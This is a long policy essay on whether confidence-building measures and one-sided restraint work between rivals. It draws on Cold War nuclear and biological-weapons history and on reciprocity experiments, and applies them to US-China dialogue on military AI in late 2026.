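Marie-France Desjardins argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) that supporters of CBMs, which were popular after the Cold War, had oversold them. She thought CBMs required as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between rivals and could fail just as easily, but achieved much less. According to the Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998), she also complained that regional security specialists were relabelling too many government initiatives as CBMs. Such relabelling distorts the evidence, because if every friendly visit while relations are improving counts as a CBM, CBMs will always accompany good relations, whether or not they helped cause them.

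A sceptic would say that CBMs are mostly a product of good relations. Two governments sign them once they have decided to get along, and stop using them when they fall out. In February 2023, for instance, Beijing did not answer the US defence secretary's call about the downing of a Chinese balloon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported.

The new AI channel was also set up while relations between the United States and China were improving. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had never done for another leader, and that the two countries have extended their tariff truce until 10 January 2027. Analysts told CNA that the détente was fragile and that Beijing was ready to answer new American restrictions with its own. If the détente breaks down, sceptics would not expect anyone to answer calls on the AI channel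 either.

The evidence from Cold War Europe is mixed. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little indication that the measures there gave either bloc confidence in the other's benign intent. Military exercises, which the measures should have made less alarming, remained a point of conflict. But SIPRI's *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004) credits the same measures with "a real part in easing tension" and in avoiding conflict. Both could be right, because the measures may have helped without building much confidence. A NATO officer who knew the date of a Soviet exercise in advance had less reason to mistake it for an invasion, even if he trusted Moscow no more than before.

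Jane Vaynman, a political scientist who studies arms control, offers another reply. She finds that uncertainty caused by domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between rivals possible. States that used to rely on informal understandings may hedge with a written, lightly monitored agreement. States that expect to be deceived may take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so by her logic Beijing might now want the Shenzhen understanding on paper, out of worry about the relationship rather than warmth.

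### Promises that give nothing up

Sceptics have a good example from Shenzhen the same week of a promise that required nothing of the leaders who made it. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without saying when it would start. Putin later acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

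Promises about AI in nuclear command mostly confirm what Kahn called standard practice. A Chinese arms control expert, writing in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, sees no major obstacle to agreeing that only humans should decide on nuclear use. A sceptic would say this is easy to agree on because it would change little.

The best reply is that a rule is easiest to agree on before anyone has built what it forbids, because no laboratory, contractor or branch of the armed forces yet depends on the technology. If automation later becomes tempting, officials will at least have to argue about breaking an old promise. But this doesn't explain why governments so rarely make early promises about things they might want.

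### Canfil on why states wait

Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible in the early stages of a technology among the obstacles to agreements on AI, citing *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article by the political scientist Justin Canfil. His reasoning also appears in an abstract that he revised in May 2026. There, Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, asks why arms control mostly deals with weapons that at least one side already has. The easy answer is that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. Canfil thinks this is incomplete, and he puts much of the blame on secrecy:

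1. A state that is ahead hides its work so that rivals can't copy it.
2. Secrecy also makes it hard for states to judge who is ahead and by how much.
3. The leader therefore has little reason to trade away an advantage that it may expect to keep.
4. By the time it discovers a fast follower, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the chance to limit it in advance has gone.

A state that overestimates its lead may reject a ban that would have left it better off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lead is worth 10 units a year to State A, and that the arms race that begins when State B catches up will leave A 30 units worse off in total. An early ban would prevent both the lead and the race, so it is worth zero. If A expects to stay ahead for five years, it values waiting at 50 − 30 = 20 units, and it waits. But if B is only two years behind, waiting is actually worth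 20 − 30 = −10 units. A should have taken the ban, but it won't find this out until B's weapon appears.

Canfil (2024) tests the theory on two little-known cases (weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea) and on data about anticipatory agreements since 1850. He concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to suspect that their lead will be short. The United States, for example, researched weather weapons seriously and then stopped, which Canfil attributes to worry that the technology might fall into the wrong hands rather than to proof that it could not work.

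Washington does not seem to have that fear about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. On Canfil's account, a government that believes its rival is far behind will delay agreeing to limits. But Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more room to approve discussions of AI, though he calls an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

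Perry World House has two answers to the claim that AI moves too fast or too secretly for agreements. The first is that agreements only need to keep up with military adoption, which is much slower than laboratory development. A new model has to become part of training, doctrine and routine before it changes how a military fights, so an agreement reached now would cover military capabilities that will keep changing for years. The second is that much military AI starts as a commercial product, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and diplomats can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

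The argument from slow absorption is strongest for nuclear command, where a mistake could be catastrophic and officers have good reason to distrust new software. It is weaker for targeting, since US forces have already used Maven in a war. It is probably weakest for cyber operations, because a cyber command could give its agents a better model without retraining an army. The crisis between A and B began with such an agent.

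Canfil's account also offers more hope for CBMs than for bans. Ignorance about relative progress traps the leader, and exchanging information reduces that ignorance. But each state would have to share some of what it hides to protect its lead.

### False confidence and one-sided restraint

A pledge could also do harm. If A had promised before the crisis to keep its agents out of B's nuclear networks, B's finance ministry might have put off the expensive work of moving the missile traffic to a separate network, and B would have faced the intruder with weaker defences than if A had said nothing.

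A state can also mislead itself by making a promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A president who has announced that humans will always be "involved" may think the matter is settled while this happens. However, Liao's remedy is to define the limits, so his warning supports replacing vague pledges with precise ones.

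Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, worry more about deliberate cheating. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China favours international controls on AI partly because American courts and agencies would enforce the rules at home while the Communist Party made sure nobody followed them in China. The other reason, in their view, is that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

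Skeptics cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with its treaties, including its secret biological weapons programme. They also argue that treaties reduced what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while an unscrupulous rival learned more.

This is a serious argument against a treaty that limits AI research or capabilities. It is much weaker against an incident line, which leaves both countries free to build whatever they like, as Lonergan notes of the new channel. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that states renounce only what they never wanted, because giving up something a state never wanted would not slow it down.

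Sceptics can argue that every measure is either undemanding and ineffective or demanding and dangerous. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) try to avoid both problems by proposing informal rules about risky military actions instead of limits on weapons. They insist that each rule must serve the national interest of the states that adopt it and still constrain them in a meaningful way. A rule requiring commanders to stop an AI agent when they lose contact with it might qualify, since it forbids leaving an agent running out of contact, which few commanders would want to do anyway.

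### Deterrence and a technological lead

Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should deny its adversaries advanced technology and develop its own as fast as possible. They think this is the only plausible way to keep "escalation dominance", meaning enough of an advantage at each level of a conflict that the enemy gains nothing by escalating.

Parts of the US government hold a milder version of this view. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would concentrate on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage the risk that a conventional war between great powers turns nuclear. Bessent has called American AI laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Even when Trump agreed to the AI alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted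 to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to AI chips three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen.

A hotline will not deter a government that is planning an attack, but the prospect of losing may. Deterrence through military strength also does not depend on the rival's honesty. According to Liao, China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their adversaries, which suggests that Beijing is not relying on dialogue either.

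But deterrence works by discouraging a decision to attack, and in the crisis between A and B nobody may have made one. More missiles would not have helped B's officers identify whose agent was in their network. Christopher LaRoche, whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article is quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

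One side's strength can also make a false alarm more frightening to the other. The Chinese expert writing for Brookings says that American missile defences and submarine tracking threaten the few Chinese weapons that would survive a first strike, and that China must strengthen its deterrent in response. Officers who fear for those weapons have more reason to read a strange signal as the start of an attack.

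Bessent seems to think a country can pursue dialogue and competition at the same time. He told an audience in New York that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and in the same remarks he spoke of continued competition. His disagreement with Dodge and Hochberg is therefore narrower than it looks. They make a strong case that talk can't replace deterrence, but not that talk is useless to a country with a strong deterrent.

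### Chinese objections to openness and crisis rules

Many Chinese strategists have opposed transparency because it can expose a weaker side's vulnerabilities, a concern unrelated to cheating. Beijing Review (2012) illustrates this with a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, in which the statesman Zhuge Liang saves an almost undefended fortress by making a much stronger enemy suspect an ambush. He would have lost if he had revealed how weak his defenses were.

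China applied the same logic to its nuclear forces. Its arsenal was once so small that an enemy might have destroyed all of it in a first strike. According to the Brookings essay, Beijing therefore relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the number of weapons secret so that an attacker could never be sure of having found them all.

The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro examined more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found four strands of this thinking: that the United States is dangerous because it is a declining power, that openness makes war more likely while power is shifting, that openness gives the opponent operational advantages, and that only the strong can use openness to deter. The last two apply readily to AI. A government that describes how it tests its warning software may be telling a more advanced rival how to fool that software. Any system of inspection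 would face the same problem.

Experience has added to the suspicion. According to the Brookings essay, China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s. The United States had indicated that it would invite Chinese scientists to its test site in Nevada, but then refused.

A different objection to rules for encounters at sea is that making encounters safer could encourage more of them. Most of these encounters take place near China, and Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, writes in Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that from Beijing's perspective a code of conduct would be "like giving seat belts to speeders". For example, if a rule halved the risk of a collision in each encounter and the US Navy responded by doubling the number of encounters, the expected number of collisions would stay the same,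 but China would have twice as many American ships off its coast. Uncrewed ships could strengthen the objection, because a navy can send them without risking sailors.

An editorial in the state-run Global Times accused Washington of publicising dangerous encounters to press China into "crisis management" on American terms. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, says that the Chinese military sees American proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative activity near territory that China claims. A study from the US National Defense University examined three incidents in which Chinese forces manoeuvred aggressively to deter American surveillance. It found that the rules were adequate but that China sometimes had reasons not to follow them. If so, new rules, such as an agreement on drone lights, would not solve much.

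One reply is that China's objection to transparency fades as it grows stronger. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, saw this beginning as Chinese officials started to treat publicised exercises and new weapons as a deterrent, though they preferred parading weapons to disclosing what they could do. China is far more powerful now, but it still trails in advanced chips, so its reasons for secrecy may last longer in AI than elsewhere. Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion of Chinese enthusiasm is also less persuasive for CBMs, because a country that is behind may welcome limits on everyone but has less to gain from opening its own programmes.

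China has itself benefited from defence channels. In autumn 2020, Beijing misread a series of American actions as signs of a possible plan to attack its outposts in the South China Sea. American officials used defence channels to say that no attack was coming, which helped calm the situation (Crisis Group, *Risky Competition*, 2022).

Hu does suggest that the two navies start with rules for the high seas, where sovereignty is not at issue, and move closer to China once they have built up practice and trust. The equivalent for AI might be to start with stray commercial agents that neither government sent, which the two could report to each other without appearing to approve of each other's spying.

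### Four questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk a country should run to stay ahead. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **Do rivals answer restraint?** GRIT assumes that they often will. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to take the benefit and give nothing back.
2. **Do channels and rules work under stress?** The calls of 2020 and 2023 had opposite results, and a line that works only when relations are good would be of little use to B's officers.
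3. **Can anyone check a promise about AI?** If a state can't tell whether its rival has kept one, it can't safely rely on the promise or punish a breach.
4. **How many states must join?** Two may be enough for drones in a particular strait, but an agent in a military network could have come from almost anywhere.

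## Do rivals answer one-sided restraint?

Governments have tried one-sided restraint often enough since the early 1960s to roughly test Osgood's hopes and Dodge and Hochberg's suspicions, but none has yet tried it by giving up something significant on AI.

| Step | What it cost | What the rival could see | Answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy stops atmospheric nuclear tests, June 1963 | Little, since a large test series had just ended | Any explosion, from its flash and fallout | Friendly gestures within days | Test ban treaty, August 1963 |
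| Nixon gives up biological weapons, November 1969 | A small arsenal with few admirers | The destruction of stocks, and one converted site | A treaty in public, a bigger weapons programme in secret | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Gorbachev stops all nuclear tests, August 1985 | Nineteen months without tests | Most explosions, from seismographs | More than 20 American tests | None while it lasted |
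| Bush withdraws battlefield nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Thousands of warheads, many already unwanted | Some withdrawals, but not the contents of bunkers | Similar Soviet cuts eight days later | None on these weapons |
| Russia promises not to deploy intermediate-range missiles first, February 2019 | Disputed | Launchers, though not always the missile inside | None | None |
| The United States stops destructive anti-satellite missile tests, April 2022 | Little | Debris in orbit | Dozens of states joined, but not Russia or China | None |

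### Kennedy's test halt

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The Soviet government largely stopped jamming the Voice of America, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he was halting production of strategic bombers. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

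The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and treated it as a partial test of ideas like Osgood's. It is still the most persuasive example of GRIT, because the treaty came only eight weeks after the speech. But both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, so neither was in a hurry to test again. Khrushchev had also agreed to receive American and British negotiators before Kennedy spoke, and Kennedy announced those talks in the same speech. Khrushchev had other reasons to want a deal, including his fear after the missile crisis and his worsening quarrel with China. The speech did not bring about the talks, though it probably improved their atmosphere.

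### Nixon and biological weapons

When Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, his advisers had already told him that the United States would lose little by giving them up. According to Bidgood and Revill, the President's Science Advisory Committee had found that the weapons acted slowly, stored poorly and were unpredictable on a battlefield. The United States had a limited stock of them and a vast nuclear arsenal. It also faced criticism at the UN and at home for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which a dramatic gesture on biological weapons would help ease. Nixon kept most of the chemical arsenal, which his officials valued more.

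Washington does not seem to have discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand. At the time, the Soviet Union was insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. Its response to the decision was slow but appears to have been favorable. American diplomats noticed signs of a change in August 1970, and the Soviet Union later submitted its own draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The two governments put forward identical texts in August 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

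Soviet leaders expanded their own biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme earlier.

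Moscow responded to Nixon's restraint in 1969 with both diplomacy and weapons research. An American official who relied on the treaty that followed would have been badly wrong, so the treaty alone is not enough to count that restraint as a success. American efforts at openness may not have helped much either. Bidgood and Revill cite a later interview in which the head of a Russian academic institute said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

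Still, Nixon's restraint did not start the Soviet programme, which was already decades old. The United States also lost little by being deceived, because it had kept the forces needed to retaliate, as Osgood advised, and could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

### Gorbachev's nineteen months

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt repeatedly and ended it only after an American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt.

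Bidgood and Revill find several reasons for the American refusal. Officials remembered that Khrushchev had started a similar halt in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some also believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the new halt began. The Soviet modernisation programme had slowed by 1985, while Ronald Reagan was in the middle of his own, and he complained to reporters that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. His officials suspected that the halt was really aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for missile defences. Soviet papers prepared for the 1986 summit in Reykjavik suggest that they were at least partly right.

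Both sides were also quick to publicize their offers. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and announced the halt publicly the next day, which convinced many in Washington that he was after publicity. Washington had invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and told reporters about the invitation shortly before Gorbachev's announcement to pre-empt it. The Soviet news agency dismissed the offer as a distraction.

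The reasoning about costly signals implies that the Soviet testing halt should have become more convincing as it went on, because a government that has just finished its tests gives up almost nothing by pausing for a few months but more by pausing for a year and a half. Alan Collins, a scholar of the period, thinks Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), think the halt improved the Soviet image among the American public and allied countries, but among only "a few" of the Reagan officials who had to decide whether to stop testing.

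It did eventually lead to some cooperation on testing. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. In 1988 the countries carried out a joint experiment in measuring explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. This was much closer to what Reagan had offered in 1985 than to what Gorbachev had asked for. A state that wants its rival to respond to its restraint may have to accept a response on a subject the rival prefers.

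### The initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The strongest case for one-sided restraint concerns tactical nuclear weapons, which both superpowers had built for the battlefield as shells, mines, depth charges and short-range missiles. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within three days, but President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country fell apart. Tactical weapons worried him most because they were small and widely scattered.

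On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. He would also take nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, end the constant alert of strategic bombers, and cancel several missile programmes. He asked Moscow to take similar steps but was ready to carry out his own whether or not it did.

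On 5 October an American delegation landed in Moscow to argue for a positive reply. Soviet officials handed the delegation's leader the speech Gorbachev would give that evening, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018). Gorbachev promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and submarines. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert and stopped nuclear tests for a year. A second exchange followed in January 1992. Bush ended production of several strategic weapons on the 28th, and the next day Yeltsin, now leading an independent Russia, promised to destroy a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its air-launched tactical weapons.

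The American cuts are fairly easy to follow. Koch reports that the United States withdrew about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with another 400 already at home. It also destroyed about half of its naval tactical weapons. The United States completed the withdrawals in 1992 but did not finish the destruction until 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017).

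Nobody outside Russia knows how deeply Moscow cut its tactical nuclear arsenal, because it never published a starting figure. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* cites estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Russian one from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. Those figures imply a combined cut of between about 16,900 and 23,600. Corin puts the total at perhaps 17,000, but Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018), say at least 25,000, a difference larger than the whole American tactical arsenal of 1991.

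Russia has said since 2004 that it cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent. Because the starting number is uncertain, Handler's range implies that between 3,750 and 5,425 could remain. The two governments exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but Koch says the Russian ones became less and less informative until the exchange stopped. The governments also meant different things by "central storage", where some of the warheads were supposed to go. The Americans thought it meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that could carry them, while the Russians meant any bunker run by the defence ministry's nuclear directorate, including those at naval bases.

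In October 2004 Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not disclosed what had become of several kinds of warhead. In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry unexpectedly declared that the initiatives remained "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter think Russia kept making cuts after disowning the pledges and finished two or three years later. Russia's political statements changed much more than its policy did. In 2023, though, Russia said it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, which had given up its last Soviet ones in 1992.

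### Would they have done it anyway?

The two sides may not have been answering each other in 1991. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of the nuclear cruise missiles on its surface ships, and the Senate had voted that same month against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush cancelled. Koch points out that the three submarines Gorbachev retired were already due to be retired under an existing treaty. Corin reports that Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament and arms control specialist, said in 1999 that the tactical weapons Moscow promised to dismantle would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway.

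It is not clear who moved first. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, says that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. If so, Gorbachev's apparently instant reply came at the end of a long discussion.

However, *Following START*, an article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, argues that the United States took significant risks in 1991. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that many senior Soviet figures doubted the American offer was genuine. The expected savings, which a Soviet official estimated at about 11 billion roubles, may have persuaded some of them. Others shared Bush's fear about the security of nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter report that an armed wing of Azerbaijan's Popular Front had tried to seize some in the early 1990s.

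The matched pledges probably made the most difference in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet tactical weapons on their soil and which neither president fully controlled. Koch suggests that their leaders would have been very reluctant to add these weapons to Russia's arsenal, but minded much less if Russia was going to destroy them as part of an exchange with the Americans. All three countries met a deadline of 1 July 1992 for sending the weapons to Russia. Without Bush's pledges, Moscow might still have scrapped its old shells eventually, but it would have had a harder time getting them back from these countries.

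The method worked less well for later presidents. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that he would cut the American arsenal by two-thirds and saw no need for a formal agreement. Putin was willing to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and got a short one in 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that both countries reduce to about 1,000 deployed strategic warheads through a joint declaration, which would not have needed Senate approval. Moscow refused to discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

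### Satellites and intermediate-range missiles

In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. It gave up little, since it had last shot down a satellite in 2008 and kept the interceptors that could do it again. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. They are the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile.

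Nearly forty states have now made the pledge, but most never had such a missile. Sarah Erickson, writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, is more hopeful about its spread, noting that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it and that in 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version. In the same annex, Tong Zhao argues that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible measure more strongly if it comes from Washington than from a third country, so he would let governments in the Global South take the lead. That seems a good idea, although it would not have removed Russia's and China's military reasons for wanting these weapons.

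Russia has had a similar experience. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced it was leaving the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The next day Putin said Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. That September he wrote to several dozen leaders about this moratorium, and in October 2020 he offered mutual inspections. Washington and NATO had long accused Russia of already fielding a missile of this kind, the 9M729, so in their view Russia had already done what Putin was promising not to do. Russia maintained that the missile was legal. It ended the moratorium in August 2025.

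Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control researcher who also wrote for the annex, argues that the pledge still did some good. In his view, Russia did not deploy the missiles on any meaningful scale while the pledge lasted, and the pledge somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He admits that a critic could attribute the lack of deployments to Russian factories being unable to build the missiles. The pledge was also conditional from the start, so it was closer to a bargaining position than to the kind of initiative Osgood had in mind.

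Stefanovich describes one recent exception. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START for a year after the treaty expired. It expired in February 2026, and in March Russia and the United States still seemed to be staying roughly within the limits, without an agreement. Each side may simply have had no pressing reason to exceed them yet.

### Students, tournaments and forty years of news

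Psychologists have tested GRIT in the laboratory, mostly with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each player scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does, but both score lower when both cheat than when both cooperate.

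Svenn Lindskold, an American psychologist, ran experiments of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s. Students played against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had fixed in advance. In the GRIT version, the opponent announced that it would cooperate, followed through, kept making the offer, and retaliated in a limited way when students took advantage. The students generally cooperated more than they did with an opponent that was competitive or that cooperated half the time regardless of what they did. In some experiments GRIT also beat tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

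Other experiments support tit-for-tat. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes a 1971 study in which pairs of male students played against one of four fixed strategies. Tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation, followed by a harsher strategy that punished every cheat twice. Two gentler strategies, which stopped retaliating after two or three rounds, drew the least. Lindskold's results may differ because the concessions in those experiments were announced, whereas an unexplained concession can look like weakness or a mistake.

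How much forgiveness is wise depends on the opponent. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. He found that a more forgiving version, which retaliates only after two cheats in a row, would have won the first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second, and it came 24th out of 63 because the opponents there were better at exploiting it. A government choosing between patience and retaliation doesn't know how readily its rival will exploit forgiveness.

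A 1965 study of 70 pairs who each played 300 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma gives some reason for patience. Cooperation fell at first, but many pairs later recovered. Still, students in a laboratory risk very little, play a round in seconds, and can see exactly what the other player did, whereas governments could not agree on whether Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty.

Records of how states behaved avoid some of these problems. Goldstein and Freeman studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about forty years. They used collections of news reports in which researchers had scored each event for how friendly or hostile it was, and then estimated how each country's behaviour depended on what it and the others had done before. A stripped-down version of their method looks like this:

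American cooperation this month = *a* + *b* × (American cooperation last month) + *c* × (Soviet cooperation last month) + chance

Here *a* is a constant, *b* measures routine, the tendency of a bureaucracy to go on as before, and *c* measures reciprocity. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2. A single Soviet gesture worth 10 points then raises American cooperation by 2 points the next month, 1 point the month after, then half a point, and so on, for a total of 4 points if the Soviet Union does nothing more. The United States would have responded, but so slightly and gradually that a leader in Moscow could easily miss it.

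Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity mixed with a good deal of routine, and the pattern differed between pairs of countries. Ward and Rajmaira (1992) used similar data on the superpowers from 1948 to 1988 but let the strength of each effect change over time. They found a marked shift in behaviour after Gorbachev came to power, so an average over forty years may not predict well how a particular leader will behave. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied the approach to 12 pairs of states and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs that were in sustained conflict.

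This is better evidence than the laboratory provides, but it covers reciprocity of every kind, not only responses to restraint. Two governments that trade insults every week push *c* up just as two that trade concessions do. The scores also cover everything from trade delegations to troop movements. A government can return a friendly speech without changing its weapons, which is roughly what Khrushchev did in June 1963. Crescenzi and colleagues report mixed evidence that states use reciprocal strategies, although such strategies do well in games.

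### What seems to produce an answer

Bidgood and Revill compare cases from 1969, 1985 and 1991 to work out when one-sided steps succeed. They think a rival is more likely to answer if it believes the other government really wants arms control, and that an expensive step that is hard to reverse helps to convince it. They also think it helps if the two countries are at similar stages of modernisation, if there is pressure at home to spend less, and if a leader has room to act, especially one the rival already knows. Bush had dealt with Gorbachev since 1985 and telephoned him before announcing his 1991 measures on television. When Gorbachev announced his test halt in 1985, he had been in power for less than five months and most of Reagan's officials hardly knew him.

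They conclude that a fair amount of trust must already exist for the other side to read a signal correctly. This is a problem for GRIT, which Osgood designed for enemies who had no trust. If governments answer restraint only when they are already on good terms, restraint uses existing trust rather than creating it. The Kennedy case is a partial exception, because he and Khrushchev had nearly gone to war the previous autumn, although they had been exchanging letters ever since.

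Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases can prove little. Only the 1991 initiatives drew a prompt response in kind. The cases are not a random sample of all such steps, but even if they were, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. All three were American or Soviet and concerned weapons of mass destruction. Historians are also more likely to study gestures that produced results than gestures that were ignored.

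More cases would not fully solve the problem, because the conditions tend to occur together. In 1991 relations were warm, both build-ups were over, both governments were short of money, and Bush handled the announcement well. In 1985 almost all of this was reversed. The comparison therefore does not show whether Reagan would have stopped testing if the only difference had been that Gorbachev telephoned first. That seems very unlikely, since Reagan wrote that December that tests would be needed for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons.

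In the recent cases, governments generally gave up things they had little further use for, and rivals followed when they had little use for them either. This differs from Osgood's mechanism, in which restraint slowly changes how an enemy sees you. It suggests that rivals are more likely to answer restraint on military AI when it covers uses that matter little to them too.

### Military AI in late 2026

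The table compares the autumn of 1991, the most favourable case, with the position of the United States and China today.

| Condition | Autumn 1991 | Military AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Warm, after cooperation over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Warmer than a year ago, but fragile |
| Stage of development | Both build-ups finished | Both still building, with the United States ahead |
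| Effect on budgets | Restraint saved money | Restraint usually costs money |
| Ease of reversal | New warheads would take years to build | A software update could take a night |
| Urgent shared fear | Warheads in the wrong hands | Perhaps AI agents that nobody controls |
| Leaders' access to each other | Direct | Direct |

The biggest obstacle to matching a rival's restraint is each side's stage of development. Reagan refused to join Gorbachev's halt on nuclear testing because he thought the United States was behind and wanted to catch up. China could give the same reason for refusing limits on advanced AI today, while the United States could refuse because it wants to keep its lead. If the United States limited its own use of AI for targeting, its rivals would probably refuse to do the same.

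The cost of restraint in military AI makes this worse. Soviet officials could tell their generals that scrapping old warheads would save billions of roubles, but keeping people in charge of targeting adds staff costs. A US Army corps that now relies on Maven would have to hire a great many analysts to work without it, and no finance ministry will press for that.

Restraint on military AI is also easier to reverse than Bush's elimination of artillery shells, which were gone once workers had taken them apart. If State A removes an AI tool from its warning centre, it still has the model, the data and the engineers, and it could put the tool back before State B noticed. The Soviet Union set an uncomfortable precedent for such concealment by hiding its biological weapons programme in civilian laboratories that had legitimate reasons to exist. B would be right to discount a pledge that rests only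 on A's choice of software.

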